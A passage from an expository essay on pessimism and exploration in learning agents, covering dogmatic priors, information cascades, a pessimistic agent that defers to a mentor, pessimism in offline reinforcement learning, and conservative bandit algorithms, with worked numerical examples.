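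The same kind of doubt could make a learner abandon its default and do nothing. Suppose the default gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while doing nothing always gives 0.4. With a penalty of $\lambda(p-0.5)^2$, the learner values the default at 0.45 if $\lambda$ is 5 and at 0.25 if $\lambda$ is 1. The more doubtful learner, with $\lambda = 1$, would do nothing, even with a long record showing that the default's average reward is 0.5.

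Learners can also have the wrong models without suspecting it. The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo analysed this case in 2016. In their equilibrium, a learner believes whichever of its models comes closest to the data, even if none of them fits. Suppose a learner considers only success rates of 0.3 and 0.4 possible for the unfamiliar option. If someone made it try the option a thousand times and the option succeeded 600 times, the learner would become almost certain that the rate was 0.4 and return to the default. Exploration cannot correct this belief unless the learner first considers a wider range of models.

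### The dogmatic prior

A learner can consider every possibility, including the true one, and still never correct a mistaken fear. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had proposed as a model of general intelligence. AIXI is a Bayesian learner that gives some prior probability to every environment that a computer program could describe. It chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward, where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and later rewards count for less. Environments with shorter programs get more prior probability, so the prior depends on the choice of programming language.

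The construction works for any policy that a computer could follow, such as "always choose the default". It adds to an ordinary prior an environment that behaves as that prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. This environment gets a share $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the agent's belief, where $\varepsilon$ can be any small positive number, and the ordinary prior keeps the rest. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent is about 91% sure that departing would mean zero reward forever. Since no reward exceeds 1, it values departing at no more than about 0.09 a round. The default is worth 0.5 a round, so the agent keeps choosing it.

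Nothing that happens while it stays can weaken the fear. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{fear}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{no fear}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{fear})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{no fear})}\times\frac{P(\text{fear})}{P(\text{no fear})}.$$

Both hypotheses make the same predictions as long as the agent follows the policy, so the first fraction on the right is always 1. The agent is still 91% sure after a million rounds, even though it learns to predict the results of its own actions very well. Leike and Hutter call this "the *dogmatic prior*" because fear makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology. In the terms used above, the agent is in a self-confirming equilibrium with its environment.

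The agent will abandon the policy only if the policy's prospects become very poor. Leike and Hutter's guarantee holds while the policy's expected future reward, averaged per round, is above $\varepsilon$. Below that level, the agent gives up little reward by leaving. A bad policy can still stay above $\varepsilon$. In their example of predicting a sequence of bits, a dogmatic agent could follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half of them right.

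The obvious reply is that the prior is contrived. Leike and Hutter say that the programming languages behind such priors should count as unnatural. Symmetry also supports the reply, because for every environment where departure leads to a reward of zero forever, there is an equally simple one where it leads to a reward of 1 forever. A prior with no bias between them would give both about the same weight, so the possible loss from departing would roughly cancel the possible gain.

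However, nobody has found a general way to exclude bad priors. One proposal is to require that programs in the chosen language have short translations into a standard language and back. Leike and Hutter calculated upper limits on the length of these translations for the dogmatic prior. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, translation adds at most 4 bits in one direction. In the other direction, the limit depends mainly on the complexity of the favoured policy, and "always choose the default" is very simple. The requirement also doesn't settle which language should be the standard, and Leike and Hutter report that an earlier attempt to define mathematically which languages are natural failed.

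Testing the resulting agents doesn't settle the question either. The usual theoretical measure of an agent's intelligence is its average performance over all environments, weighted by a prior. Leike and Hutter proved that under some priors, a policy of doing nothing gets nearly the highest possible score.

In the two-option example, a much lower probability of disaster is enough to keep the learner from trying the unfamiliar option. Suppose the learner believes that trying this option once leads to zero reward forever with probability $w$, and that otherwise the option gives a reward of 0.6. It then values leaving the default at $(1-w)\times 0.6$, which is below the default's 0.5 whenever $w$ is more than one sixth. If $w$ is 25%, the learner values leaving at 0.45, so it would stay with a default that gives 0.5 but leave if the default's average fell below 0.45. The probability in Leike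 and Hutter's construction is as high as 91% because they wanted a prior that would hold the agent to any policy, however bad.

The objection is therefore effective against the claim that an unbiased universal learner would become dogmatic. It is weaker against learners whose designers choose their priors, because the designers may want the learner to fear leaving an approved policy, as with the pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter later proposed. Leike and Hutter note that the problem affects Bayesian learners generally if their priors can be weighted arbitrarily. A learner avoids the problem if it knows it can recover from any mistake and gives more and more weight to the distant future. It has no permanent punishment to fear, and it acts optimally in the long run.

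### Pessimism traps in groups

Groups can also settle on a poor choice because their members learn from one another. In 2022, the philosopher Jennifer Morton described pessimism traps, focusing on people who face poverty, prejudice or discrimination. They may have to choose between an ambitious goal, such as a demanding degree, and a modest alternative that pays reasonably well. The ambitious goal takes years of work with a real risk of failure, and there is strong evidence that people from the same group rarely succeed at it. Choosing the modest goal can then be rational, but it leaves their pessimism unchanged and adds to the evidence that discourages others. Morton argues that telling people to be optimistic is too simple a remedy.

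Blum, Diana and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimism Traps and Algorithmic Interventions*, modelled these traps as information cascades, which economists have studied since the early 1990s. People choose in turn between two actions, one of which pays 1 and the other nothing. Initially, both are equally likely to be the better one. Each person receives a private signal that points to the better action with probability $p > 1/2$. They also see what everyone before them chose, but not how it turned out. Someone who finds the two actions equally good follows their own signal.

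The first person follows their signal. If the second person's signal agrees, both choose the same action, and the third person sees two choices in its favour. Even if the third person's signal points the other way, two signals outweigh one, so the third person copies the others. From then on each choice is the same whatever the person's signal, and it tells later people nothing. A cascade has begun. The formula that Blum and colleagues derived for the probability that it settles on the worse action simplifies to

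$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

When signals are right 60% of the time, the probability of a cascade on the wrong answer is about 31%, and a cascade begins after fewer than four people on average. When signals are right 90% of the time, that probability is about 1%. In simulations without any intervention, groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 people did about equally well, because people who join after a cascade has begun add no information.

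The people in a wrong cascade are not very confident. If each person's signal is right 60% of the time, someone who looks only at the earlier choices should think there is about a 69% chance that the group is right. Another thousand people making the same choice should not raise that figure, since each was copying. The belief is weak, but it lasts because nobody acts in a way that would test it.

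Blum and colleagues asked how a government could end a wrong cascade with a temporary subsidy for the better action. If the subsidy is too small, nobody changes their choice. If it is too large, everyone takes the subsidized action, so later people learn nothing from those choices and the old pattern returns when the payments stop. A subsidy of the right size persuades only people whose private signal already favours the better action, so choices reveal signals again. When signals are right 60% of the time and a wrong cascade has just begun, this works if the subsidy is between about 20% and 54% of the reward for being right.

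Since most signals are correct, choices drift towards the better action. The group has to go from two more choices for the worse action to two more for the better one, a net change of four. If each signal is correct 60% of the time, the balance shifts by 0.2 per person on average, so the subsidy lasts for about 20 people. After that, the new cascade continues without payments.

This version assumes that the government knows which action is better. Blum and colleagues also considered several groups with different best actions, where the government doesn't know what those actions are or which group a person belongs to. If the government draws the subsidy at random from a suitable range, the payment will sometimes be the right size to reveal a person's signal. They proved that with enough time, every group very probably reaches the right cascade. This takes longer when signals are weak or when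 members of some group rarely appear.

The model leaves out much of what Morton described. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that it includes neither the long investment that ambitious goals require nor the risk of failure. The evidence is also different, because Morton's pessimists have reason to think that people like them fail when they try, while people in the model see only that others chose something else. The subsidy is a remedy for groups that are wrong about their chances. If discrimination does make success unlikely, the pessimistic belief is true, and encouraging people to act on their private hopes would not help them.

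Copying also differs from a single learner's avoidance, where someone has to try the unfamiliar option to produce the missing evidence. In a cascade, the evidence already exists in people's private signals, but their choices no longer reveal it. If 101 people whose signals are each right 60% of the time told each other their signals, the majority would be right about 98% of the time, without anyone having tried either action.

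Seeing other people's results would also end a wrong cascade. In the cascade model, one visible result would be enough, because the worse action always yields nothing. The customers in Banihashem and colleagues' study could see earlier results but still needed a few optimists to find the better option reliably. Members of a cascade can get stuck without being pessimistic or averse to ambiguity. They reason correctly from what they see, and the same reasoning can also keep a group on the better action.

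## The view that some mistakes should stay uncorrected

A false belief is worth correcting only if the risk of testing it is acceptable. Suppose the unfamiliar option actually succeeds 60% of the time, but every try also carries a 0.3% risk of an accident, after which the learner never earns anything again. If the learner values each round at 99% of the one before, always choosing this option is worth about 0.46 a round, less than the default's 0.5. Experience is a poor way to find this out, because the learner has a 55% chance of getting through 200 tries without an accident, and by then the option will probably look clearly better than the default. If the accident does happen, the learner has no later rounds in which to use what it has learned.

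On this view, a learner that never tests some of its beliefs about danger is working as it should. One argument for this view concerns irreversible mistakes, and another concerns learners that cannot test anything because they learn only from a fixed dataset.

### Why testing everything ends badly

Cohen, Catt and Hutter studied agents that leave no error uncorrected in the long run. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), they call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\nu$ that a computer could simulate,

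$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\right]=0$$

with probability 1. Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before round $t$, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the future reward the agent can expect from that point, and $V^*_\nu$ is the most that any policy could expect from the same point. The standard is lenient about past mistakes. An agent that has fallen into a trap where all rewards are zero counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. Regret is a stricter measure, since it compares the agent with what was possible at the start.

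Even this lenient standard is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues proved that, under one assumption about the true environment, any event either happens to an agent that meets it or becomes inaccessible to that agent, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

The proof starts from the fact that repeated failure can't rule out later success. Suppose an agent tries some course of action 1,000 times with poor results and then gives it up. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but would give the maximum reward forever after the 1,001st try. The agent never makes that try, so it behaves the same way in this environment as in the true one and gets less than the maximum reward in both. It therefore stays below the best possible value forever in an environment where it is supposed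 to become optimal. To avoid this, an asymptotically optimal agent must keep retrying every course of action that it continues to have the chance to try.

The assumption, called No Heaven, is that no sequence of actions in the true environment brings nearly maximal rewards forever. Without it, the agent might already be earning the maximum and could stop searching without losing anything. The three best-known asymptotically optimal agents keep trying everything even if the assumption is false.

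If destruction remains possible, some course of action leads to it with at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ in situations that keep recurring. The agent takes that course repeatedly, so its chance of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, this bound is about 37% after 1,000 attempts and 1 in 22,000 after 10,000.

The agent can escape destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent never again gets a recognizable opportunity with even a small chance of destroying itself. This is normal for a chess program, but for a person or an autopilot it would mean a huge loss of ability. Cohen and colleagues point out that even a pen can give someone in a mental hospital the means to destroy themselves. Calling the agent "incapacitated" therefore depends on a judgement about what acting in the real world involves,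 which isn't part of the mathematics.

The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It applies to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, and it does not establish when disaster would occur. A learner that knows it faces an ordinary bandit problem can safely test an option forever. Much of reinforcement learning theory similarly assumes that the learner can get from any situation back to any other. Cohen and colleagues reply that this assumption is false in the real world, and that an algorithm relying on it may fail catastrophically when it does not hold.

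The theorem also does not rule out exploration that eventually stops. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives nothing until some unknown round and then 1 in every round after that, but this round has an even chance of never coming. A Bayesian agent that values each round at 90% of the one before gains by trying the second action at the start. If it tries again in round 100 and still gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is down to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent should stop for good. If the action starts giving rewards in round 150, the agent will lose 0.5 in every later round without finding out.

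One of the three researchers had faced a similar choice as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a lot.

### An agent that assumes the worst and defers to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that avoids such experiments and still learns. It starts with a countable set of models of the world, gives each a prior probability and updates these by Bayes' rule. In every round it ranks the models by their current probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a set share $\beta$ of its belief. For each policy it could follow, it works out the expected future reward under each of these top models and keeps the lowest figure. It then picks the policy whose lowest figure is highest:

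$$\pi_t^\beta=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}),$$

where $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ is the set of top models.

The share $\beta$ sets the degree of pessimism. Suppose the agent knows that the default is worth 0.5 a round. It also assigns 90% probability to a model in which the unfamiliar option is worth 0.6, 7% to one in which it is worth 0.4, and 3% to one in which trying it once ends all reward.

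| $\beta$ | Models the agent considers | Worst case for the unfamiliar option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.6 only | 0.6 | Unfamiliar option |
| 0.95 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 | Default |
| 0.99 | All three | 0 | Default |

On its own, an agent with $\beta = 0.95$ would stay with the default forever. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, who can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent also keeps probabilities over what the mentor's policy might be and updates them whenever the mentor acts. Each round, it samples one world model and one mentor policy according to their probabilities, then calculates how much reward that mentor would get in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero whatever it does.

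In the example, suppose the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and the agent is sure that the mentor always takes the unfamiliar option. The agent's worst-case value is the default's 0.5. The agent draws the 0.6 model 90% of the time and then defers if the margin is below 0.1, so it defers in 4.5% of rounds. If the mentor takes the option and succeeds, the result rules out the model in which all reward ends and brings the 0.4 model's probability just below 5%. An agent with $\beta = 0.95$ would then consider only the 0.6 model and take the option itself.

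Cohen and Hutter proved that, in the limit, the value of the agent's own policy is at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls to zero. As long as the mentor might do much better, the agent keeps deferring from time to time and uses the results to correct its estimates of the value of the mentor's actions.

### Why the safety guarantee needs an error

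The main safety result covers any event $E$ that has never happened. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time. Either an action by the mentor brings it about or it never happens. In this formula, $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true model $\mu$. The constant $c_E$ compares it with the prior probability of another model, $\mu_E$, which agrees with the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

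Suppose $w(\mu)=0.1$, $c_E=0.01$ and $\beta=0.9999$. The bound is then $1-0.0001/0.001$, or 0.9. It would rise to 0.99 if $\beta$ were 0.99999 and fall to 0, which is no guarantee at all, if $\beta$ were 0.999. To get a useful guarantee here, the agent has to take into account all but about one ten-thousandth of its belief.

The proof depends on $\mu_E$ staying in the set of top models. As with the dogmatic prior, no evidence can favour the true model over $\mu_E$ until $E$ happens. In the example, $\mu_E$ starts out 1% as probable as the true model and stays that way however many rounds go by.

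Misleading observations can still lower the absolute probability of $\mu_E$ by making the true model less probable. Cohen and Hutter showed that the true model's probability has at most a one in ten chance of ever falling to a tenth of its prior value. Unless that happens, $\mu_E$ keeps more than a tenth of its initial probability of 0.001, so its probability stays above $1-\beta$. The models outside the top set have a combined probability below $1-\beta$, so $\mu_E$ must be in the top set.

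When $\mu_E$ is in the top set, any action that would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers any action with a positive worst case and defers to the mentor if there is none. The researchers assume that real rewards always stay above some small positive amount, so the agent will not keep facing worst cases of zero forever.

If $E$ would not end all reward, $\mu_E$ is false, and the agent is safe only because it never finds this out. Evidence against $\mu_E$ would remove the agent's reason to avoid $E$, and only causing $E$ would provide decisive evidence. The agent gives $\mu_E$ a probability of about 0.1%, but acts on it because it judges each policy by its worst case. In the last section's 91% example, by contrast, the dogmatic prior put most of the agent's belief in the threat.

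This helps designers a lot because they don't have to list the disasters they want to prevent, or be able to recognize one when it happens. A rule against specific harms would miss any they had not thought of. Here, the agent's models only have to include programs that can check, within limits on time and memory, whether the disaster has occurred.

### What the agent gives up

The guarantee covers good events as well as bad ones. If $E$ is the first use of the unfamiliar option, with the same numbers as above, there is at least a 90% chance that the agent never tries the option before the mentor does. If neither ever tries it, the agent loses 0.1 per round permanently. The first use of a better medicine is as unprecedented as the first use of a poison, and the agent has no way to avoid the poison without also avoiding the medicine. Someone who accepts the guarantee has to think that avoiding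 unknown disasters is worth more than finding unknown improvements.

The agent can still outperform its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. The mentor earns 0.75 on average. They proved that the agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is. The agent has seen the mentor pick both sides, so choosing heads is not a new action.

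If the mentor only ever picked tails, however, choosing heads would be an unprecedented event, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably never do it. The agent can combine and repeat the best of what its mentor does, but the theorems give no reason to expect it to discover anything better.

The coin example also shows a weakness in relying on the mentor. Suppose an observer watches the choices to test whether the coin is fair. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would have only a small chance of ever becoming 99% sure that the coin was biased towards heads. With the pessimistic agent, the observer is certain to reach that point eventually. By the main theorem, a very pessimistic agent probably doesn't make the choice that finally convinces the observer, so the mentor usually does. The mentor tosses a fair coin as before, but adds the result to a record that the agent has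 already skewed. A mentor who would almost never cause some harm when acting alone may therefore cause it in a situation the agent has created.

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is an ideal whose choices nobody could compute unless its set of models were very simple. Their performance results hold only in the limit, so they don't establish how many rounds the agent needs to match its mentor. The researchers explain that no bound on regret is possible in general environments, because an early mistake may lead into a trap. They also cite experiments from 2003 in which always planning for the worst possible result did more harm than good.

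The safety bound applies to the agent's whole lifetime, but designers would struggle to use it. They cannot calculate $c_E$ for an event they cannot describe, and any fixed $\beta$ leaves some events unprotected. In the example above, an event with a $c_E$ of 0.001 instead of 0.01 would have a bound of 0. Letting the mentor make every choice for a long initial period would help by making the true model more probable. If this raised $w(\mu)$ from 0.1 to 0.8, the original bound would rise from 0.9 to about 0.99.

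The more serious assumption is that the agent's set of models includes the true one. In theory, a large enough set makes this easy to satisfy, but any agent that anyone could build would have a much smaller set. If the true model were missing, the proof would no longer show that a model predicting disaster stays in the top set.

### Pessimism about a fixed record

A system that learns from a fixed dataset may have good reason to be pessimistic even if nothing dangerous can happen. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the caution of offline reinforcement learning methods to researchers' usual practice of treating the learned policy as final. Correcting the policy's errors through later experience was therefore never part of the task.

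A learner soon corrects an overestimate by acting on it, but it can't do this if it has only a fixed record, and choosing the option with the highest estimate will tend to select the largest overestimate. Suppose the default is known to be worth 0.5, and the record also contains ten tries of each of 20 other options, whose true success rate is 40%. The chance that at least one of them succeeded six or more times is 97%. A greedy learner would choose the luckiest of these and lose 0.1 a round for as long as its policy stayed in use. A pessimist with the confidence level used earlier, $\eta=1.5$, would be misled only if an option had succeeded at least nine times, and the chance of that is about 3%.

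This problem also occurs in larger systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2019 finding that standard algorithms trained only on a fixed record did worse than the policy that produced the record, even when that policy was mediocre.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call the cause spurious correlation. Each estimate may be right on average, but the learner chooses using the same data that produced the errors, so it favours options it happens to have overestimated. To counter this, they use the pessimist's lower bound, subtracting from each estimate a penalty $\Gamma$ at least as large as its likely error.

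A short argument shows why this works when there is a single choice to make. Write $\mu(a)$ for the true value of option $a$ and $\hat\mu(a)$ for its estimate. Let $\hat a$ be the pessimist's choice and $a^*$ the best option. If no estimate is off by more than its penalty, then

$$\mu(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat\mu(\hat a)-\Gamma(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat\mu(a^*)-\Gamma(a^*)\ \ge\ \mu(a^*)-2\,\Gamma(a^*).$$

The middle step holds because the pessimist chose the option with the highest penalized estimate. It therefore loses at most twice the penalty on the best option, however little it knows about the others. If the record contains 1,000 results for the best option, the penalty at the same confidence level is about 0.04 and the loss is at most 0.08. With ten results, the limit on the loss is 0.77, which is too high to be useful. Jin and colleagues proved a similar result for decisions with many steps, where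 the penalties along the best policy's path add up. For a class of problems with a linear structure, they also proved that no method can have a much better worst case.

Sentenac and colleagues point out that in bandit problems with one round to play, an optimist's worst-case loss compared with the best option is about as small as a pessimist's, so that kind of optimality isn't unique to pessimism. The pessimist does better when the comparison is with the policy that produced the record, which is often the one already in use. Suppose the record has 9,990 results for one option and 10 for another. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the researchers' upper bounds on how much a learner could lose by replacing the old policy for one round are 0.32 for an optimist and 0.01 for a pessimist. A hospital replacing a treatment that works reasonably well would have good reason to prefer the pessimist's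 lower bound.

Pessimism can also go further than the data require. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this can be "equally damaging in precluding the discovery of good policies". They are concerned about methods that penalize every step separately. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an estimated value of 0.6 and a margin of error of 0.2, and the alternative is a known 0.5 per step. Penalizing each step gives the plan a value of 4, below the alternative's 5. But all ten estimates are unlikely to be too high by the full margin. If the errors are independent, the margin for the total is only about 0.63. Subtracting that from the estimated total of 6 leaves 5.37, so the learner should choose the plan.

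Xie and colleagues proposed a method that applies pessimism once, to the value of a whole policy from its starting point. It considers every set of value estimates that fits the record and is consistent from one step to the next, and takes the lowest total. With enough data, the policy it chooses cannot be much worse than the one that produced the record. Their first version is too slow to run on large problems. They also give a practical version, but its guaranteed error shrinks more slowly, in general with the fifth root of the amount of data rather than the square root.

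### What happens when the learner starts to act

The argument from fixed records no longer applies once a learner with a record can also act, but the learner's pessimistic estimates may remain and keep it from exploring. Sentenac and colleagues' learner switches between pessimistic and optimistic choices. It sets a benchmark slightly below the reward that its pessimistic choice guarantees. Each pessimistic round adds a small surplus over this benchmark, and the learner makes an optimistic choice only if its accumulated surplus covers the worst plausible result.

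Suppose the default guarantees 0.5 and the benchmark is 0.45, so each default round earns a credit of 0.05. After four successes in ten tries, the unfamiliar option's lower bound is about 0.01, so another try could fall short of the benchmark by 0.44. A learner with nine rounds could never build up enough credit to cover that shortfall. A learner that knows it has 1,000 rounds can count future credits in advance, so it could make about 100 tries straight away even if the option's lower bound never improved. The method relies on later rewards to make up for losses, so it offers no protection if one try could end all future rewards.

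In experiments with simulated robots, pessimistic estimates have caused almost the opposite problem. These systems usually have a policy that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward each action will lead to. *Cal-QL* (2023) describes how a critic trained to be conservative can underestimate good, familiar actions. When the robot starts to act, worse new actions can then look better by comparison. For example, if training has lowered the estimate for an action worth 0.5 to 0.2, a new action worth 0.3 will seem like an improvement. The robot then abandons what it had learned, and its performance drops before it improves.

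*Cal-QL* prevents this by keeping the critic's values at least as high as those of a reference policy. *Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2024) adopts that correction and leaves the policy unchanged for the first 200 attempts while the critic adjusts. In these systems, excess caution in training leads to rash changes later because the learner compares new results with estimates that were never meant to be accurate.

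Two studies from 2026 suggest discarding the old critic. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the policy learned from the record but gave it a new critic, which was first warmed up on the same record for only 0.5% of the training steps. In a difficult three-cube task, the inherited critic's values stayed low throughout the period of acting, while the new critic's rose quickly. Across eight groups of tasks, the new critic generally matched or beat the old one. The clearest gain for one algorithm was on a set of puzzles, where its success rate rose from below 40% to about 70%. On three simpler tasks, the two critics gave mostly similar results.

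The algorithms in that study had no explicit penalty for uncertainty. The researchers suggest that the critic became pessimistic because most recorded attempts had failed and their low rewards lowered its estimates for earlier steps. They present this as an assumption, and another explanation fits the same results.

Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, compared pretrained critics with randomly initialized ones on six robot tasks, using the same pretrained policy for both. Pretraining the critic helped little or not at all, and on several tasks it slowed learning. They attribute this to a mismatch between the pretrained critic, which learns the value of actions under the robot's current behaviour, and fine-tuning, which requires their value once that behaviour has improved. The mismatch remained even when the initial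 policy succeeded nearly every time, and three methods of improving the critic with the recorded data alone failed to remove it.

More varied experience did help. Dong and colleagues trained several policies on the same data and let each of them act, which gave the critic results for a wider range of actions. Performance was 26% better on average than with a pretrained critic. Whichever explanation is right, both studies suggest that a learner should not trust old value estimates very far once it can collect new evidence. In both, a robot that failed could start again, so this conclusion doesn't carry over to irreversible mistakes.

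The value of pessimism also depends on whether the learner's new task resembles the old one. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies that range from optimistic, with the highest predicted reward, to pessimistic, with the least uncertainty. The most pessimistic policy did best when the robot's task was the same as in the recorded data, and the most optimistic did best when the researchers changed the rewards and the way the simulated world responded. The same reversal appeared in four settings with different tasks and data.

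The paper's solution is to keep a range of policies from training and learn which to use in each situation while acting. On average, this did better than the comparison methods on both familiar and new tasks. A designer who chooses one degree of caution in advance has to guess how similar the future will be to the record, because the record contains no information about that.

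## The view that a small allowance for trying things is enough

A designer who worries about rash experiments can limit the losses they cause and still let the learner run them. In the two-option example, the designer might let the learner fall up to 10% behind what the default would have earned by then. This allowance grows with every round, so the learner can eventually try the unfamiliar option often enough to find that it succeeds 60% of the time. On this view, even a small allowance is enough, and excess caution is permanent only if there is none.

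Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, worked out the standard version. They describe a fictional company, Zonlex, whose manager suspects that a different web page would earn more but cannot afford to lose over 10% of revenue at any point. Ordinary optimistic algorithms experiment most heavily at the start, when the company has nothing saved. The researchers therefore require, after every round $t$, that

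$$\mu_{a_1}+\mu_{a_2}+\dots+\mu_{a_t}\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0,$$

where $\mu_{a_s}$ is the average reward of the option chosen in round $s$, $\mu_0$ is that of the default, and $\alpha$ is the share the learner may lose. The difference between the two sides is the learner's budget. The rule concerns average rewards, so a run of bad luck with a good option does not count as a violation.

### How Conservative UCB works

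Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, adds a budget check to the usual optimistic rule (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound"). In each round it takes four steps:

1. It computes a lower and an upper confidence bound for every option. For the default, both equal $\mu_0$, which the learner knows from long use.
2. It picks out the option with the highest upper bound.
3. It calculates what the budget would be after choosing that option, valuing the new try and all earlier tries at their lower bounds.
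4. If the result is zero or more, it chooses the option. Otherwise it plays the default.

The algorithm uses optimistic estimates to choose what to try and pessimistic estimates to check whether its budget allows the trial. It needs both. A greedy learner that estimated the unfamiliar option's value at 0.4 would never propose it, and its budget would accumulate unused.

In the two-option example with $\alpha=0.1$, the learner has to average 0.45 a round, so each default round adds 0.05 to the budget. The learner has no results for the unfamiliar option at first, so it assumes a try will yield nothing and reduce the budget by 0.45. It therefore needs nine default rounds before it can try the option once. With $\alpha=0.01$, a default round adds only 0.005 and a try uses 0.495, so the learner needs 99 default rounds. With $\alpha=0$, the budget never grows, so the learner never tries the option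 and the error is permanent.

Later tries use less of the allowance, because good results raise the lower bound. The table assumes that the learner starts with no data on the unfamiliar option, that the option's results average exactly 0.6, and that the confidence level is $\eta=1.5$, as before.

| Allowance $\alpha$ | Default rounds before the first try | Default rounds in total | Total loss from default rounds |
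|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 54 | 5.4 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 736 | 74 |
| 0.001 | 999 | about 7,670 | about 767 |
| 0 | No try ever | All | 0.1 a round, without end |

With a 10% allowance, the learner soon chooses the better option in every round. If the allowance is 0.1% and there are only 1,000 rounds, the learner makes just one try, in the last round, so it keeps its false belief almost as long as it would with no allowance.

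If the unfamiliar option succeeded only 40% of the time, the learner would give it up after about 150 tries, the same as an optimistic learner without a budget. But the budget would require about 450 default rounds between those tries, so the loss of 15 would be spread over about 600 rounds.

### The price of the allowance

Wu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, Conservative UCB keeps to the rule in every round and has a regret over $n$ rounds of at most the order of

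$$\sqrt{nKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of options besides the default, and $L$ is a factor that grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$ and depends on the confidence level chosen for the learner's bounds. The first term is the usual regret of an optimistic learner, and the second is the regret added by the budget. Halving $\alpha$ doubles the second term, but a longer run increases it only through $L$.

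The two-option example shows where the second term comes from. After $n$ tries averaging 0.6, the learner can count on a total of only about $0.6n-\sqrt{1.5n}$, and the rule requires $0.45n$ for those rounds. Its default rounds have to cover the shortfall, $\sqrt{1.5n}-0.15n$. This never exceeds $1.5/(4\times 0.15)=2.5$, because the shortfall shrinks again after about 17 tries. At 0.05 a round, covering 2.5 takes 50 default rounds. (The table has 54 because the newest try has no result yet.) More generally, if the default is worse than the best option by $\Delta_0$, the default rounds cost about

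$$\frac{L}{4(\Delta_0+\alpha\mu_0)}\times\frac{1}{\alpha\mu_0}\times\Delta_0\ <\ \frac{L}{4\alpha\mu_0},$$

with 1.5 in the role of $L$. A worse default makes each of these rounds more expensive, but the learner then needs fewer of them, so the price stays below a fixed limit.

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Wu and colleagues proved a lower bound on the order of the larger of $\sqrt{Kn}$ and $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which matches their upper bound except for the logarithmic factor. Suppose $\alpha=0.001$, the default is worth 0.5 and there are 10,000 rounds. The learner may then lose 5 in total. If rewards have a variance of 1, it takes about 100 tries to tell whether an option is 0.05 better than the default or 0.05 worse. If the option is worse, those tries use up the whole allowance. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many tries and lose twice as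 much, so the learner cannot do it within the allowance. The lower bound holds even if the learner has to meet the requirement only in the last round.

These results assume that each option has a fixed average reward. If rewards can change in any way, the bound that Wu and colleagues proved on the reward lost by a similar method grows with $1/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$. They left open whether a better method exists.

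### Why saving up first does worse

A simpler plan, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to play the default until the budget can cover everything an optimistic learner might lose, then explore without further checks. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and the possible loss is about $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$. With $\alpha=0.1$, building a budget of 100 at 0.05 a round takes 2,000 rounds. In the two-option example, the learner loses 200 before it first tries the other option, which Conservative UCB would try in round ten. A run four times as long would double the wait.

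Before it has any data on the options, BudgetFirst builds up enough budget to cover the total loss from exploring. Conservative UCB needs only enough to cover the next try, and it uses the results so far to check whether it has enough. Good options also add to the budget. Each round of the 0.6 option actually adds 0.15, three times as much as the default, although the learner needs some results before it can count on this. BudgetFirst's worst-case guarantee multiplies the ordinary regret by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, whereas Conservative UCB's only adds a term to it.

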